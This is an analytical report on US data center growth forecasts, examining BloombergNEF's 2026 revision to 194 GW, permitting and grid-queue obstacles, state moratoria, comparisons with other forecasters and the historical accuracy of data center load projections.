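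Permits can delay even a well-funded project, such as a data center campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned to power it with two separate gas plants. Each plant's application included a commitment to keep nitrogen oxide emissions just under 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter federal rules apply. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, state regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The regulators received about 7,155 public comments and postponed their decision.

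Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also run on gas, and the site still had no pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

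### Can first-time developers build gigawatt campuses?

First-time developers are behind 52 of the 100 largest projects. Those 52 total 87 GW, equal to 59% of all the growth in the base case. If all of them were due by 2035, each change of ten percentage points in the share of this capacity that BNEF assumes will be built would raise or lower the forecast by 8.7 GW.

BNEF also calculates a **scaling factor**, which is the size of a project divided by the size of the largest project its developer has already delivered. For example, a developer whose largest completed project is 100 MW has a scaling factor of 8.7 if it announces an 870 MW campus. The median for the 100 largest projects was 8.7 in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 2.1 in the first quarter of 2015.

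The median may understate how inexperienced developers are. A first-time developer has delivered nothing, so its scaling factor would require dividing by zero. If BNEF had treated those 52 factors as infinite, the median of the 100 would be infinite too, so it must have left these developers out, given them some other value, or used a list with fewer of them. If it left them out, a typical project by an *experienced* developer is almost nine times as large as anything that developer has built.

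But the scaling factor exaggerates the difficulty, because developers build large campuses in phases. Suppose a company's largest data center is 200 MW, and it plans a 1.74 GW campus with a first phase of 300 MW. The scaling factor is 8.7 for the whole campus but only 1.5 for the first phase, and the company can learn from each phase before it builds the next.

BNEF's Arnold said at the July briefing covered by Inside Climate News that inexperience raises "execution risks" but does not necessarily lead to more cancellations. BNEF has found that these risks usually shrink once construction begins, though it thinks they may be rising in West Texas.

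Knuhtsen and colleagues describe several delays at newer developers:

- **DataOne, New Jersey.** DataOne had never built a US data center when it planned to deliver 50 MW to the cloud company Nebius in four months. Some suppliers were late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the building. The job took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry. At the end of 2025, about 25 MW was running of the 100 MW promised by then.
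- **Core Scientific, Texas.** Permit problems, a redesign for newer chips, bad weather and construction problems delayed its campus in Denton. The company missed its target of delivering 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025.
- **Energy Abundance.** The company announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026. Satellite images showed no physical progress.

The delays at DataOne and Core Scientific lasted months, so they hardly affect a forecast for 2035. But if Data City is never built, a tracker that recorded the full plan will overstate its pipeline by 5 GW.

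### Why do developers ask several utilities for power?

A developer that wants one campus may apply to several utilities because it does not know which one can connect it first, what each will charge for grid upgrades, or which local officials will approve the site. Until recently, applying was also cheap. Large developers also hold land in several places and quietly drop the sites that do not work out, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

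Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW campus and requests power for it from five utilities. The requests add 2.5 GW to the utilities' queues, but at most 0.5 GW will be built. Each utility has to study its request as if it were real, which delays the other applicants.

Knuhtsen and colleagues report that US utilities had more than 1,000 GW of large-load requests by June 2026, up from just over 500 GW in December 2025. In April, ERCOT alone was assessing more than 410 GW of requests, more than 87% of it for data centers. Record electricity demand in Texas is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the Texas requests to be "phantom" data centers.

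Utilities can discourage such requests by charging fees, requiring deposits, or setting a minimum bill that a customer must pay even if it uses less power than it requested. The developer in the example above would then have good reason to withdraw four of its five applications. That would shrink the five queues by 2 GW in total without reducing the number of data centers built.

This probably accounts for much of the drop when Ohio Power's tariff cut its pipeline from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. BloombergNEF considers the Ohio result stronger evidence than it has for "maturity requirements", which are basic conditions that applicants must meet before joining the queue. It found minimal evidence that strict requirements speed up connections. The Ohio figures do not show how many of the withdrawn requests were duplicates and how many were for campuses that developers abandoned.

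Texas has combined the two approaches. Its Senate Bill 6 requires applicants to document that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, and accept terms under which the grid operator can curtail their power. Speculative filings have since slowed, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The fee is tiny next to the cost of a gigawatt campus, so the other conditions may have mattered more.

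Other states are adopting similar rules. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that public backlash, changing state policies and the way utilities earn profits have complicated the effort. Utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so a long queue can help them justify new investment.

Shorter queues should make 194 GW easier to reach, because utilities can spend more time on projects that have land and money. They should not reduce BNEF's forecast much, since BNEF starts from announced projects, not from requests made to utilities.

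### Is half of the capacity due in 2026 late or canceled?

In its coverage of the July forecast, Tom's Hardware wrote that developers would delay or cancel close to half of the US data centers planned for 2026. The claim is based on a narrower prediction about delays worldwide by the research firm Sightline Climate.

In February 2026, Sightline was tracking 777 data centers of more than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reports that at least 16 GW of this capacity was due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Of the capacity expected in 2025, 26% was delayed. Wang concluded that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 could be late.

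Sightline Climate (2026) described this in a press release as *global* capacity unlikely to open before the end of the year. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) also reported it that way and attributed the expected delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition.

On 1 April, Bloomberg reported Sightline's figures for the United States, and other outlets then emphasized cancellations. The headline of *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026) describes them as "Slated to Be Canceled or Delayed". Sightline had invited this reading with its own headline that half of the 2026 pipeline "may not materialize".

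Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record in Sightline's data, and Wang expected 2026 to surpass it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline mostly tracks large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. Their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% in six months for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation.

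Delays of a year or so would reduce the 2035 total only modestly. BNEF expects about 15 GW to open each year in the early 2030s, so if every project opened a year late, capacity in 2035 would be about 179 GW. That is still 69% more than BNEF forecast in December 2025.

### Local opposition

Counts of the projects stopped by local opposition vary widely, partly because some trackers include delays.

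| Source of the count | Period | Projects | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNEF | 2026, up to the July briefing | 20 | Cancellations |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | 75 ($130 billion) | Blocked or delayed by opposition |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 ($68 billion) | Blocked or delayed by opposition |
| Relae | Third quarter of 2025 | 7 | Canceled after opposition |
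| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 ($64 billion) | Canceled after opposition |

The figures for Data Center Watch, a research project, come from Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Stan also reports that the number of opposition groups had doubled to 833, in 49 states. Relae's figures come from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's data by refusing permission or banning data centers through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

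BNEF analyst Limandibhratha said in July that public opposition was a factor but not yet a major one. Relae's count for the following quarter suggests opposition was growing. The $64 billion of canceled projects equals about 4% of the $1.5 trillion in planned US data centers that GlobalData counted in April. If cancellations continued at that quarterly rate for two years, they would remove about a third of the planned spending GlobalData counted, though developers would also add new projects.

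Knuhtsen and colleagues found that developers often withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose, then submit a new design or move to a friendlier county. Such cancellations delay construction but don't necessarily reduce the total capacity built nationally.

### State moratoria and the November elections

In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause data center development. Governor Kathy Hochul gave regulators up to a year to write rules protecting electricity customers, the environment and the grid, Latitude Media reported. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that supporters of the AI industry feared other Democrats would follow. By August, legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states, and more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping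 Data Center Industry* (2026).

Many of these measures apply where developers planned little capacity. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers had planned less than 5 MW in Maine, where the legislature passed a statewide ban that the governor vetoed in April. In September, their firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW in areas with local restrictions faced a delay. Most of the rest already had protections or would not need the affected approval until after the pause ended.

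Texas, the largest US market, matters far more. On 3 August, Republican Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection in ERCOT and halted new connections in the meantime (Capstone, *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*, 2026). On 21 September, the state also stopped issuing environmental permits, which affects on-site power (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, 2026). Developers could then get neither new grid connections nor permits for their own gas plants.

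The elections on 3 November made a longer pause likely. Democrats won governorships from Republicans in states with 37% of planned US capacity (Jassem, 2026, *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure*). Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had promised a moratorium until the state passes new laws. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states where the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause.

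Estimates of the capacity affected depend on which states and projects they include. Orennia, an energy analytics firm, put it at 191 GW, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). The similarity to BNEF's 194 GW is a coincidence, because Orennia counted planned capacity that faces new risk, much of which might never have opened anyway, while BNEF forecast the total capacity in operation in 2035.

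*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) uses data from the project tracker Cleanview to count 158.6 GW of planned data centers in nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or already imposed a pause. Texas accounted for 88.4 GW of that. Another 69.2 GW was in states where the winning candidate for governor wanted to change tax breaks or other rules without a pause.

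Most of the winners promised temporary pauses. In Texas, ERCOT aims to file its audit report on 10 December, and Abbott could reopen permitting before leaving office. Barkin and colleagues estimate that the freeze will last about eight months if it continues until the legislature's regular session ends on 31 May 2027, and close to a year if developers must wait for new rules to take effect. Republicans still control the Texas Senate, so any new law will require a compromise.

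A one-year pause would have a small effect on the 2035 forecast. If the nine states in Thomas's count account for 41% of the 15 GW BNEF expects to open each year, delaying all their projects by a year would lower the 2035 total by about 6 GW. Permanent rules could lower it much more, especially if they restrict on-site gas. A gas plant needs an air permit, often from an agency that answers to the governor. Texas has more planned on-site gas than any other state.

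### How much is already under construction?

Despite these obstacles, developers are building more than ever. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counted 60 GW under construction in October, apparently worldwide. More than 24 GW of that was at 40 campuses due to open in 2027. Most of those campuses were over half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment installed outside. Developers had also signed nearly $1 trillion of binding leases in 2026.

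SemiAnalysis expects 33.8 GW to open in 2027 in the 20 US states with the most upcoming capacity. Of that, 25 GW was already under construction by November, according to Barkin and colleagues. If even just those 25 GW open on time, the United States will add far more that year than the 14 GW a year in BNEF's base case, and the 10 GW record for grid connections will no longer be a useful guide.

The investor Brad Gerstner of Altimeter said that SemiAnalysis's forecast of 43 GW for 2027, since raised to 50 GW worldwide, was too aggressive and that about 25 GW was more likely. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues dismissed this as a "hunch".

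Thomas's count of 56.7 GW of US capacity under construction also suggests that the 2030 forecast is within reach. Added to the 47 GW operating at the end of 2025, it makes about 104 GW, or 88% of the 118 GW that BNEF expects in 2030. Some of the 56.7 GW may have opened after the end of 2025, but none of it needs a new site. The count could be too high if it includes the full size of campuses where only the first phase has started.

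Evidence from contracts and the rental market is also strong. Large electricity users, including data centers, had signed construction or supply agreements for 195 GW by the first quarter of 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. The real estate firm CBRE found record construction in the first half of the year and a vacancy rate of only 1.4% in the main markets (Vincent, 2026). It also found that local approvals now constrain new sites, as power and fiber-optic connections already did.

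SpaceX shows how quickly a determined developer can move. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that the company had 3.6 GW under construction in early November and aimed to build about 13 GW in 2027, and it identifies sites for more than 9 GW of that. At the average pace BNEF gives for developers other than hyperscalers, a project takes more than eight years.

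Construction under way in 2026 mostly supports BNEF's forecast for 2030, not the 76 GW it expects to open in the following five years.

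## Did other forecasters raise their figures too?

Most other forecasters raised their figures too, some by about as much as BloombergNEF. Few of them forecast as far ahead as 2035, so 2030 is the best year for comparison. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 figure by 52%.

S&P Global reported that its 451 Research division raised its 2030 forecast by 56% in ten months, from 117.1 GW in June 2025 to 183.2 GW in April 2026. The forecast was 134.4 GW in a September 2025 update, quoted in MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?*. It then rose another 36% by April, over roughly the same months as BNEF's revision.

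The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, published new scenarios in February 2026. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. EPRI says on its page that this range of demand is 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios, and Carter and colleagues put the increase at 55–65%. The "doubling" in the headline of *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) refers to the growth in that share between now and 2030, not to the change in EPRI's forecast.

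Bank of America now expects data centers to add about 125 GW of load in five years and total US electricity demand to grow by 4.1% a year through 2030, according to Utility Dive's *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (2026). A year earlier, the Bank of America Institute (2025) reported a forecast of 2.5% annual growth through 2035, with data centers responsible for only a fifth of the growth.

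Rhodium Group, a research firm, kept its 2025 forecast as a baseline and added a higher case in April 2026. Data centers use 14% of US power generation in 2030 and 18% in 2035 in the higher case, compared with 10% and 12% in the baseline.

### Forecasts that hardly moved

The International Energy Agency (IEA) left its central forecast almost unchanged. In April 2025 it projected that data centers worldwide would use about 945 TWh in 2030, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gave 950 TWh.

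The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* acknowledged that larger project pipelines and increased investment seemed to call for a higher forecast, but judged that shortages would limit growth until 2030. For example, manufacturers can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide through 2027, roughly the pace in the IEA's forecast. The IEA thinks growth after 2030 could be higher than it projects, once suppliers have built more factories.

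Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which studies data centers for the US Department of Energy, raised its forecast by less than it appears from its headline figures, because the new ones are for 2030 instead of 2028. In December 2024, it projected that data centers would use 6.7–12% of US electricity in 2028. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects 11.8% in 2030, or 649 TWh, with a range of 9.5–15.3%. Its central estimate for 2028 is 464 TWh, which is in the middle of the laboratory's earlier range.

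The EIA forecasts total electricity use in detail only two or three years ahead. In October 2026, it expected use to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year*. Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* puts 2025 use at 4,195 TWh, so total use would grow by about 160 TWh over the two years. The illustrative estimates for BNEF's forecast have data center use rising from 243 TWh in 2025 to 610 TWh in 2030. If that use grew by the same percentage each year, data centers would account for about two-thirds of the growth the EIA expects through 2027.

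The EIA's long-range projection seems much lower than BNEF's. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* lists an EIA projection that data centers could make up 33% of the electricity used in commercial buildings by 2050. For that share to equal the roughly 1,170 TWh implied by BNEF's forecast for 2035, commercial buildings in 2050 would have to use about 85% as much electricity as the whole country did in 2025.

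| Forecaster | Previous figure | New figure | Target year | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNEF | about 78 (Dec. 2025) | 118 (July 2026) | 2030 | GW of installed capacity | Projects |
| BNEF | 106 (Dec. 2025) | 194 (July 2026) | 2035 | GW of installed capacity | Projects |
| 451 Research | 117.1 (June 2025) | 183.2 (April 2026) | 2030 | GW of grid power | Data center market data |
| EPRI | New range is 60% higher | 9–17 (Feb. 2026) | 2030 | % of US electricity | Projects |
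| Lawrence Berkeley | 6.7–12 for 2028 (Dec. 2024) | 11.8 (June 2026) | 2030 | % of US electricity | Chip and server shipments |
| Rhodium Group | 10 (Sept. 2025) | 14, high case (April 2026) | 2030 | % of US generation | Faster growth rate applied to its baseline |
| Bank of America | 2.5, to 2035 (July 2025) | 4.1, to 2030 (July 2026) | See figures | % annual growth, all US demand | Chip forecasts (2026) |
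| IEA | 945 (April 2025) | 950 (April 2026) | 2030 | TWh worldwide | Server shipments |
| EIA | 4,379 (May 2026) | about 4,360 (Oct. 2026) | 2027 | TWh, all US electricity | Short-term outlook |

The EIA's October figure is calculated from its growth rates.

### Why do forecasts for 2030 differ by 100 GW?

BNEF's Limandibhratha said in July that the highest and lowest estimates of installed US capacity in 2030 were about 100 GW apart, Utility Dive reported. If 451 Research's 183 GW is the highest, the lowest is a little over 80 GW.

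The IEA's forecast may be among the lowest. Its 2025 report *Energy demand from AI* projected that US data centers would use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%. That implies about 425 TWh in 2030, or an average load of 49 GW. At 59% utilization, the rate that fits BNEF's forecast for 2030, this load would require 82 GW of capacity.

#### Capacity, peak load and average load

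Smith and colleagues' forecast is 25% higher than BNEF's in capacity but only 6% higher in average load. Their 649 TWh is an average load of 74 GW, which they convert to 148 GW of grid connections by assuming that data centers use about half of the capacity they request. BNEF's 118 GW at 59% utilization is an average load of 70 GW.

The assumed utilization rate can also change the energy forecast without changing capacity. In one of Smith and colleagues' scenarios, servers that run finished AI models are busier and draw more power when idle, which raises data centers' energy use in 2030 from 649 TWh to 782 TWh with the same equipment.

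Utilities often use a third measure, peak load, which is the highest load a customer reaches. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, reported that its large data centers' average load was 82% of their peak load in 2024. This percentage, called a load factor, is higher than a utilization rate because most data centers never draw all the power they are built for. For example, a site with 100 MW of capacity, an average load of 59 MW and a load factor of 82% has a peak load of 72 MW. A forecaster could reasonably report 100, 72 or 59 MW for that site.

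#### Existing sites and on-site power

451 Research and BNEF forecast different totals for 2030 partly because they count existing capacity differently, at 64.4 GW and 47 GW respectively in 2025. Their growth forecasts are closer than their totals. 451 Research expects capacity in 2030 to be 2.8 times its 2025 figure, and BNEF expects 2.5 times. If BNEF's 47 GW grew as fast as 451 Research expects, it would reach about 134 GW, 16 GW above BNEF's forecast.

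451 Research's total is higher than BNEF's even though it includes only power from the grid, while BNEF's also includes data centers that run on their own gas plants. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15–27 GW of data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Adding that capacity to 451 Research's total would widen the gap.

Some companies that would benefit from a boom still doubt the higher figure. Chris Taylor, chief executive of the battery developer GridStor, told S&P Global, "I'll take the under on the estimate", though he considered even the lowest forecasts shockingly large.

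#### Which projects count

EPRI's scenarios show how much forecasts based on the same list of projects can differ. According to Marshall, the lowest scenario includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The highest includes all projects in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning.

Suppose a list has 50 GW under construction, 40 GW in advanced planning and 100 GW in early planning, and "most" means 90%.

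| Stage | Listed | Lowest scenario | Highest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 50 GW | 45 GW | 50 GW |
| Advanced planning | 40 GW | 10 GW | 40 GW |
| Early planning | 100 GW | 0 GW | 30 GW |
| Total | 190 GW | 55 GW | 120 GW |

The 65 GW difference comes entirely from assumptions about completion. Almost all of it is in projects that have not broken ground.

#### Projects, chips or requests

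A list of projects shows where developers want to build, but not how much they will finish. Chip forecasts avoid that problem because companies rarely buy expensive processors without somewhere to run them. Smith and colleagues start with expected shipments, estimate how many servers will be in use each year, multiply by the power each draws, and add the power used by cooling and other equipment.

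The main difficulty with this method is deciding which country the chips will go to. The data Smith and colleagues used for custom AI chips, such as Google's, had no separate US figure, so their central case assigns the entire world supply to the United States. Bank of America started with 208 GW of new computing equipment worldwide, assigned half to North America and added 20% for cooling and other systems, according to Equity research's *BofA* (2026):

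*208 GW × 50% × 1.2 ≈ 125 GW*

With the 64% US share in BNEF's AI-chip scenario, the same calculation would give 160 GW.

Chip forecasts also change quickly. Smith and colleagues found that the newest data projected up to half as many AI chip shipments in 2030 as earlier data had, but higher revenue, because manufacturers were moving to fewer, more powerful chips. They consider shipment forecasts especially uncertain beyond the six months to two years that existing orders cover.

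Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, but their US figure for 2030 is about 50% higher than the IEA's early 2025 estimate. They attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments.

Forecasts based on requests for grid connections tend to be too high, according to Carter and colleagues. The utilities and grid operators that receive those requests therefore have to decide how much of each one to believe.

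### How utilities and grid operators forecast

Utilities have long forecast demand from homes and small businesses with statistical models, but those models do not work for a few enormous new customers. For these customers, utilities usually start with the amount of power each one requests and reduce it based on past experience or judgment. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consulting firm Grid Strategies, lists what a utility needs to estimate for each project, including whether and when it will open, how fast its load will grow, how high its peak will be, and how much energy it will use.

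Georgia Power, for example, allows for the chance that a customer will choose another utility, abandon the project or use less power than it requested. Suppose a developer requests 1,000 MW. If the utility sees a 50% chance that the developer will choose it and a 70% chance that the project will then be completed, and expects it to use 80% of the power requested, the forecast rises by 280 MW:

*1,000 MW × 50% × 70% × 80% = 280 MW*

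The first percentage matters most for a national total. If a developer asks five utilities to supply one 500 MW campus and each estimates a 20% chance of being chosen, their forecasts add up to 500 MW before the other reductions. If each estimates 50%, the total is 1,250 MW. The combined forecast could therefore be far too high even if every utility thought it was being cautious.

#### PJM and ERCOT

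Grid operators combine utilities' forecasts for a whole region and can adjust them. In PJM, utilities ask the operator to add particular large customers to its regional forecast. By September 2025, these requests could have added up to 27 GW to PJM's forecast for 2030, on top of the growth in peak demand of about 30 GW that PJM already expected between 2025 and 2030. PJM was still evaluating the requests when Wilson, Meyer and colleagues published their report.

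In January 2026, PJM lowered its forecast of peak demand in the summer of 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). Few other forecasters lowered theirs during this period, but a 2% cut for 2027 is weak evidence about demand in the 2030s.

ERCOT's forecast includes only a fraction of the requests it receives. It expected peak demand in Texas to grow by about 53 GW between 2025 and 2030, including about 18 GW for industry, hydrogen, and oil and gas. That left at most 35 GW for data centers. When ERCOT updated the forecast in April 2025, it had 130 GW of large-load requests. If three-quarters were for data centers, as they had been in December, the forecast included at most about a third of the requested data center capacity by 2030. ERCOT may have expected some of the rest to open later.

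The IEA reported that requests to ERCOT had grown to more than 230 GW by January 2026, and used them to illustrate why project pipelines alone cannot predict demand.

#### 90 GW or 65 GW?

Wilson, Meyer and colleagues added up forecasts from utilities and grid operators across the country, which together expected data centers to add roughly 90 GW to peak demand between 2025 and 2030. Market analysts' reports supported only about 65 GW. The team concluded that the utilities' forecasts were probably about 25 GW too high, because some projects would open later than expected or not at all.

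The utilities also seemed to overestimate how steadily new customers would use power. Their forecasts implied an average load factor of 96% for all new demand, compared with Dominion's 82% for large data centers. Growth in off-peak use explains part of the difference, but Wilson, Meyer and colleagues suspected that some utilities assumed close to 100% for data centers, which they called unrealistic.

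The 65 GW figure was already old because it came from the investment bank TD Cowen's mid-2024 forecast of chip shipments. The team checked it against newer reports and Cleanview's project data, which showed about 60 GW due to open before 2029. Within eight months, several market forecasts had risen well above 65 GW.

| Forecast | Published | Data center growth, 2025–2030 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
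| 451 Research | September 2025 | 73 GW | Grid power |
| Utilities and grid operators | November 2025 | 90 GW | Peak load |
| Grid Strategies' market benchmark | November 2025 | 65 GW | Power demand |
| BNEF | December 2025 | 37 GW | Installed capacity |
| 451 Research | April 2026 | 119 GW | Grid power |
| Lawrence Berkeley | June 2026 | about 87 GW | Grid connections |
| BNEF | July 2026 | 71 GW | Installed capacity |
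| Bank of America | July 2026 | 125 GW | Data center load |

The Lawrence Berkeley figure is its average growth of 17.4 GW a year multiplied by five years. The 451 Research and BNEF figures are their 2030 totals minus their 2025 totals.

The newer forecasts weaken the case that the utilities' forecasts were too high, but they do not show that the utilities were right. The newer forecasts are for data center capacity, while the utilities forecast growth in peak demand. If a data center's peak is 72% of its capacity, as in the earlier example, 119 GW of capacity would add about 86 GW to peak demand, slightly less than the utilities expected.

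Grid Strategies had not published a newer comparison by the end of August 2026, when its *Load Growth Forecast Reports* still listed the 2025 edition as the latest.

### Is agreement among forecasters independent evidence?

Forecasters who raise their figures within a few months of each other may all be responding to the same news. A newly announced 10 GW campus may appear in BNEF's pipeline, EPRI's list of projects and a utility's queue. If each forecaster gives the campus a 50% chance of opening, each adds 5 GW to its forecast, but the campus is no more likely to open because they agree.

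Forecasters also use one another's work. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues note that market analysts rely partly on data from utilities and developers, so analysts' forecasts are not a fully independent check on those of utilities. Carter and colleagues created Rhodium's high case because recent estimates had exceeded the highest ones from a year earlier. Its 14% figure for 2030 helps show how such growth would affect the grid, but it adds almost no evidence that the growth will happen.

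Agreement between a forecast based on projects and one based on chips is more informative, because the companies that build data centers are different from those that make processors. BNEF's project-based base case implies about 610 TWh in 2030, and Smith and colleagues' chip-based central estimate is 649 TWh. BNEF's project list could include too many speculative campuses, and Smith and colleagues' chip shipment figures could be wrong, but neither error would affect the other forecast.

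The two methods share a major uncertainty because chip orders and new campuses both depend on a few technology companies' spending plans. If those companies cut back, both forecasts would be too high. The close match also depends partly on assumptions, including 59% utilization for BNEF and the laboratory's decision to count all custom AI chips as American.

BNEF's 2035 figure has much less support. The forecasts from Smith and colleagues, EPRI and 451 Research stop at 2030. Rhodium's 18% for 2035 is close to BNEF's 20%, but Rhodium got it by applying a faster growth rate to its baseline. The IEA forecasts to 2035 but considers the years after 2030 much more uncertain, and those years account for more than half of BNEF's July increase.

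### From conservative to mid-range

Press reports disagreed about how aggressive BNEF's December forecast was. Marshall considered BNEF a conservative forecaster. Utility Dive called 106 GW "one of the more aggressive load growth estimates to date", but noted that few others had attempted firm forecasts for 2035.

BNEF's forecast for 2030 was better described as "conservative". BNEF expected data centers to add only 37 GW between 2025 and 2030, well below the 65 GW that Grid Strategies drew from market analysis. The Department of Energy had attributed 50 GW of new peak demand by 2030 to data centers. There were few forecasts for 2035 to compare with BNEF's.

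In July, BNEF's analysts again called their base case relatively conservative and placed it in the middle of other firms' estimates for 2030. Their December figure of 78 GW would have been at or below the bottom of that 100 GW range, so part of the July revision brought BNEF closer to forecasts that were already higher. For example, 451 Research's September 2025 forecast for 2030 was already above BNEF's July figure.

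The other forecasts were rising too. BNEF's 2030 figure was 58% of 451 Research's in December and 64% in July, so most of the gap remained. BNEF's forecast is in the middle of the range, which shows that its assumptions are not unusual, but the whole range could be too high or too low.

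## How reliable have data center load forecasts been?

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. Around 2000 they greatly overestimated how much electricity computers would use, and in 2016 they didn't foresee the growth that AI would soon bring. Since 2023 they have mostly underestimated the number of data centers, though their estimates of energy use have been more accurate.

### From the dot-com boom to the AI boom

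On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* published an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". The article, reprinted in Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, estimated that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. It also claimed, as quoted in American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo*, that the internet was using 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity, and that all computers and chips together accounted for 13%. It predicted that half of the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Half of the electricity used at the time was about 1,800 TWh, well above the 1,170 TWh or so that BNEF's latest forecast implies for data centers in 2035.

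Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate against measurements. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, reports that correcting the assumptions cut the internet's estimated share of US electricity by a factor of eight, to about 1%. All office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3%, rather than 13%, even counting the power used to manufacture it. By 2010, data centers used about 2%, according to Trellis' *Stop worrying about IT power consumption*.

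The forecast was wrong mainly because it overestimated how much power computers already used. Mills assumed that a computer and monitor drew 1,000 watts, when measurements showed 150 to 200. Mills also defended the total by citing US companies' sales of $400 billion of computer hardware in a year. Koomey replied that spending is a poor guide to power use, since companies were spending more on mainframes than ten years earlier while each mainframe drew less than half as much power. National statistics didn't fit Mills's claim either. Growth in electricity sales slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year after 1995, just as internet use took off.

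That last check has a different result today, because the growth in electricity use that the EIA expects for 2026 is large enough to include the data center growth implied by BNEF's forecast.

In a much more careful projection in 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data centers had used about 61 TWh in 2006 and would use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. Koomey's figure of 2% for 2010 equals roughly 75 TWh, so use had grown less than half as fast as the agency projected. Companies had installed fewer servers than expected, partly because of the 2008 financial crisis and partly because new software let one server do the work of several. The agency had also published lower scenarios in which operators became more efficient.

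Growth then stopped, and data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, according to a later estimate by the laboratory that *Large Load Literature Review* (Srinivasan and Frick, 2025) summarizes. In 2016 the laboratory projected that use would stay nearly flat until 2020. Use instead began to climb in 2017, as operators installed servers with graphics processors for AI, and reached 176 TWh in 2023. Forecasters had learned from the earlier overestimates that efficiency could offset growth, but they did not foresee a new kind of server that drew far more power.

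Recent forecasts have often been too low. In 2024, EPRI projected that data centers would use 5–11% of US electricity by 2030, according to Srinivasan and Frick. In July 2026, BNEF put the share at 5.9%, already above the low end of EPRI's range for 2030. BNEF's December 2025 forecast was 6.5 GW too low for a date only weeks away, though much of that error came from a miscount.

Smith and colleagues now put US data center electricity use in 2024 at 192 TWh, at the low end of the range their laboratory published in December 2024. They also lowered their figures for earlier years slightly, mainly because newer data showed fewer graphics processors shipped in 2023 and 2024 than earlier data had. A forecaster can therefore underestimate how many data centers open and still overestimate the electricity they use, especially if the new ones fill slowly.

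| Forecast | Projection | Later estimate | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Half of US electricity for the digital economy within a decade | Data centers used about 2% in 2010 | Power per computer |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2007 | Over 100 TWh in 2011 | About 75 TWh in 2010 | Number of servers |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | Nearly flat until 2020 | Rising from 2017 | AI servers |
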